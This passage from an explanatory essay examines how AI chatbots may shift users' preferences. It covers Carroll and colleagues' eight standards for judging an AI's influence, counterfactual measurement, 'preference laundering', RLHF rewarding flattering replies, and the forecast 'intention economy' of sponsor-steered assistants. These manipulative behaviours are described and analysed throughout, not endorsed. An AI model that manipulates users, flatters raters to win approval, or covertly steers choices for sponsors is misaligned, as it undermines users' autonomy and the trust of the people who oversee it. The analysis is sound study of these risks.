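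The scores alone don't show whether this is wrong. If the AI had been giving Bob piano lessons that he hated until he could play, good teaching might have produced the same scores. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a serious objection to each.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
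| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can ignore every earlier objection to its influence |
| The person at the start | The AI gains nothing directly from changing their mind | It may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | People can still develop | It gives no credit for improvements that the AI makes possible |
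| The person at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | It rules out influence | The AI may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person now, considering only the next step | The AI has no reason to plan long-term influence | Some influence works in one step, as clickbait does |
| A version of the person that someone has chosen as the right one | It can correct for known biases | Someone has to choose, and may choose badly |
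| Every version the person could become, each of which must be at least as well off as without the AI | No version loses out | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging an AI's actions by the preferences a person had at the start can harm that person, though it may seem the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into a life he came to hate and keep him there because he had once wanted it.

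The preferences people have before they use a chatbot aren't a neutral standard either. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's priorities change with age, hunger and hardship, and that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Denise might change her mind about rent caps because she read a study or argued with a friend. A company that held her to the opinion she had when she installed the app would ignore what she had learned since.

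For this reason, Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence against what would have happened without it. Suppose news reports would have won over 5 of the 15 users anyway. The bot's influence would then be 10 points. A company that only compared users before and after talking to the bot would overestimate it. To avoid this, the company would also have to track similar people over the same period who hadn't discussed the subject with the bot.

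That still leaves the question of which influences are acceptable, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow a legitimate change, such as one that comes from thinking through all the information, but perhaps not an illegitimate one. Telling them apart requires knowing why the person changed. Kanwal and Tran want developers to look at how preferences develop over time, including whether people have good information, are free from manipulation and endorse the changes on reflection.

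But influence can also produce the endorsement. Bob the believer, for example, is glad that he found out what he considers the truth. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually turns its own aims into its users' wishes. One limited check is to tell people how a chatbot influenced them and ask again, as Salvi and colleagues did with the sponsored books. This identifies preferences that people drop when they learn how the chatbot influenced them, but it wouldn't identify Bob's.

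Companies that train on approval have already chosen which version of a user's preferences to judge by, perhaps without noticing. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is similar to judging by the preferences a person ends up with, because raters score a reply after reading it, when a persuasive or flattering reply may have affected their judgement. They remain cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help each other without a theory that resolves these questions.

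### The intention economy

In *Beware the Intention Economy*, published at the end of 2024, Chaudhary and Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that technology companies have long sold people's attention and will next compete to influence and sell their intentions. A university statement about the article describes AI assistants that would forecast a person's decision, influence it and sell the developing intention to companies in real time, before the person had made up their mind. For example, if a user mentioned being overworked, an assistant might offer to book a cinema ticket.

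Meta and OpenAI already use chats to choose advertisements, so a user who describes a plan to a chatbot may see an advertisement that fits the plan. The experiments on advertising show that a chatbot could steer people's choices if a company told it to.

The central prediction is still unconfirmed. The evidence in the Cambridge statement doesn't include a market in which companies bid for forecasts of what a chatbot's user is about to want, or a major chatbot that steers its answers for a sponsor. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that OpenAI says it won't let advertisements alter ChatGPT's replies, but outsiders would have trouble checking that promise. They consider personalised advertisements inside the replies "just a step away", which is also a forecast.

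Chaudhary and Penn's evidence is mostly about what companies have said they want. It includes OpenAI's 2023 request for data that expresses human intention, a Shopify director's remark about chatbots getting "the user's intent", and an Apple tool that helps predict what people will do next with their apps. Chaudhary and Penn call the intention economy an "aspiration" of the industry. But any useful assistant has to work out what people intend, such as that Denise wants a letter to her landlord, so these examples are weak evidence of a plan to sell or manipulate people's intentions.

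Stronger evidence would be a contract to pay a chatbot company for changing users' decisions, or instructions for its bot to favour a sponsor. Researchers without access to these could send the same request from many test accounts before and after a sponsor began paying, then compare the recommendations. They would need to know when the payments began.
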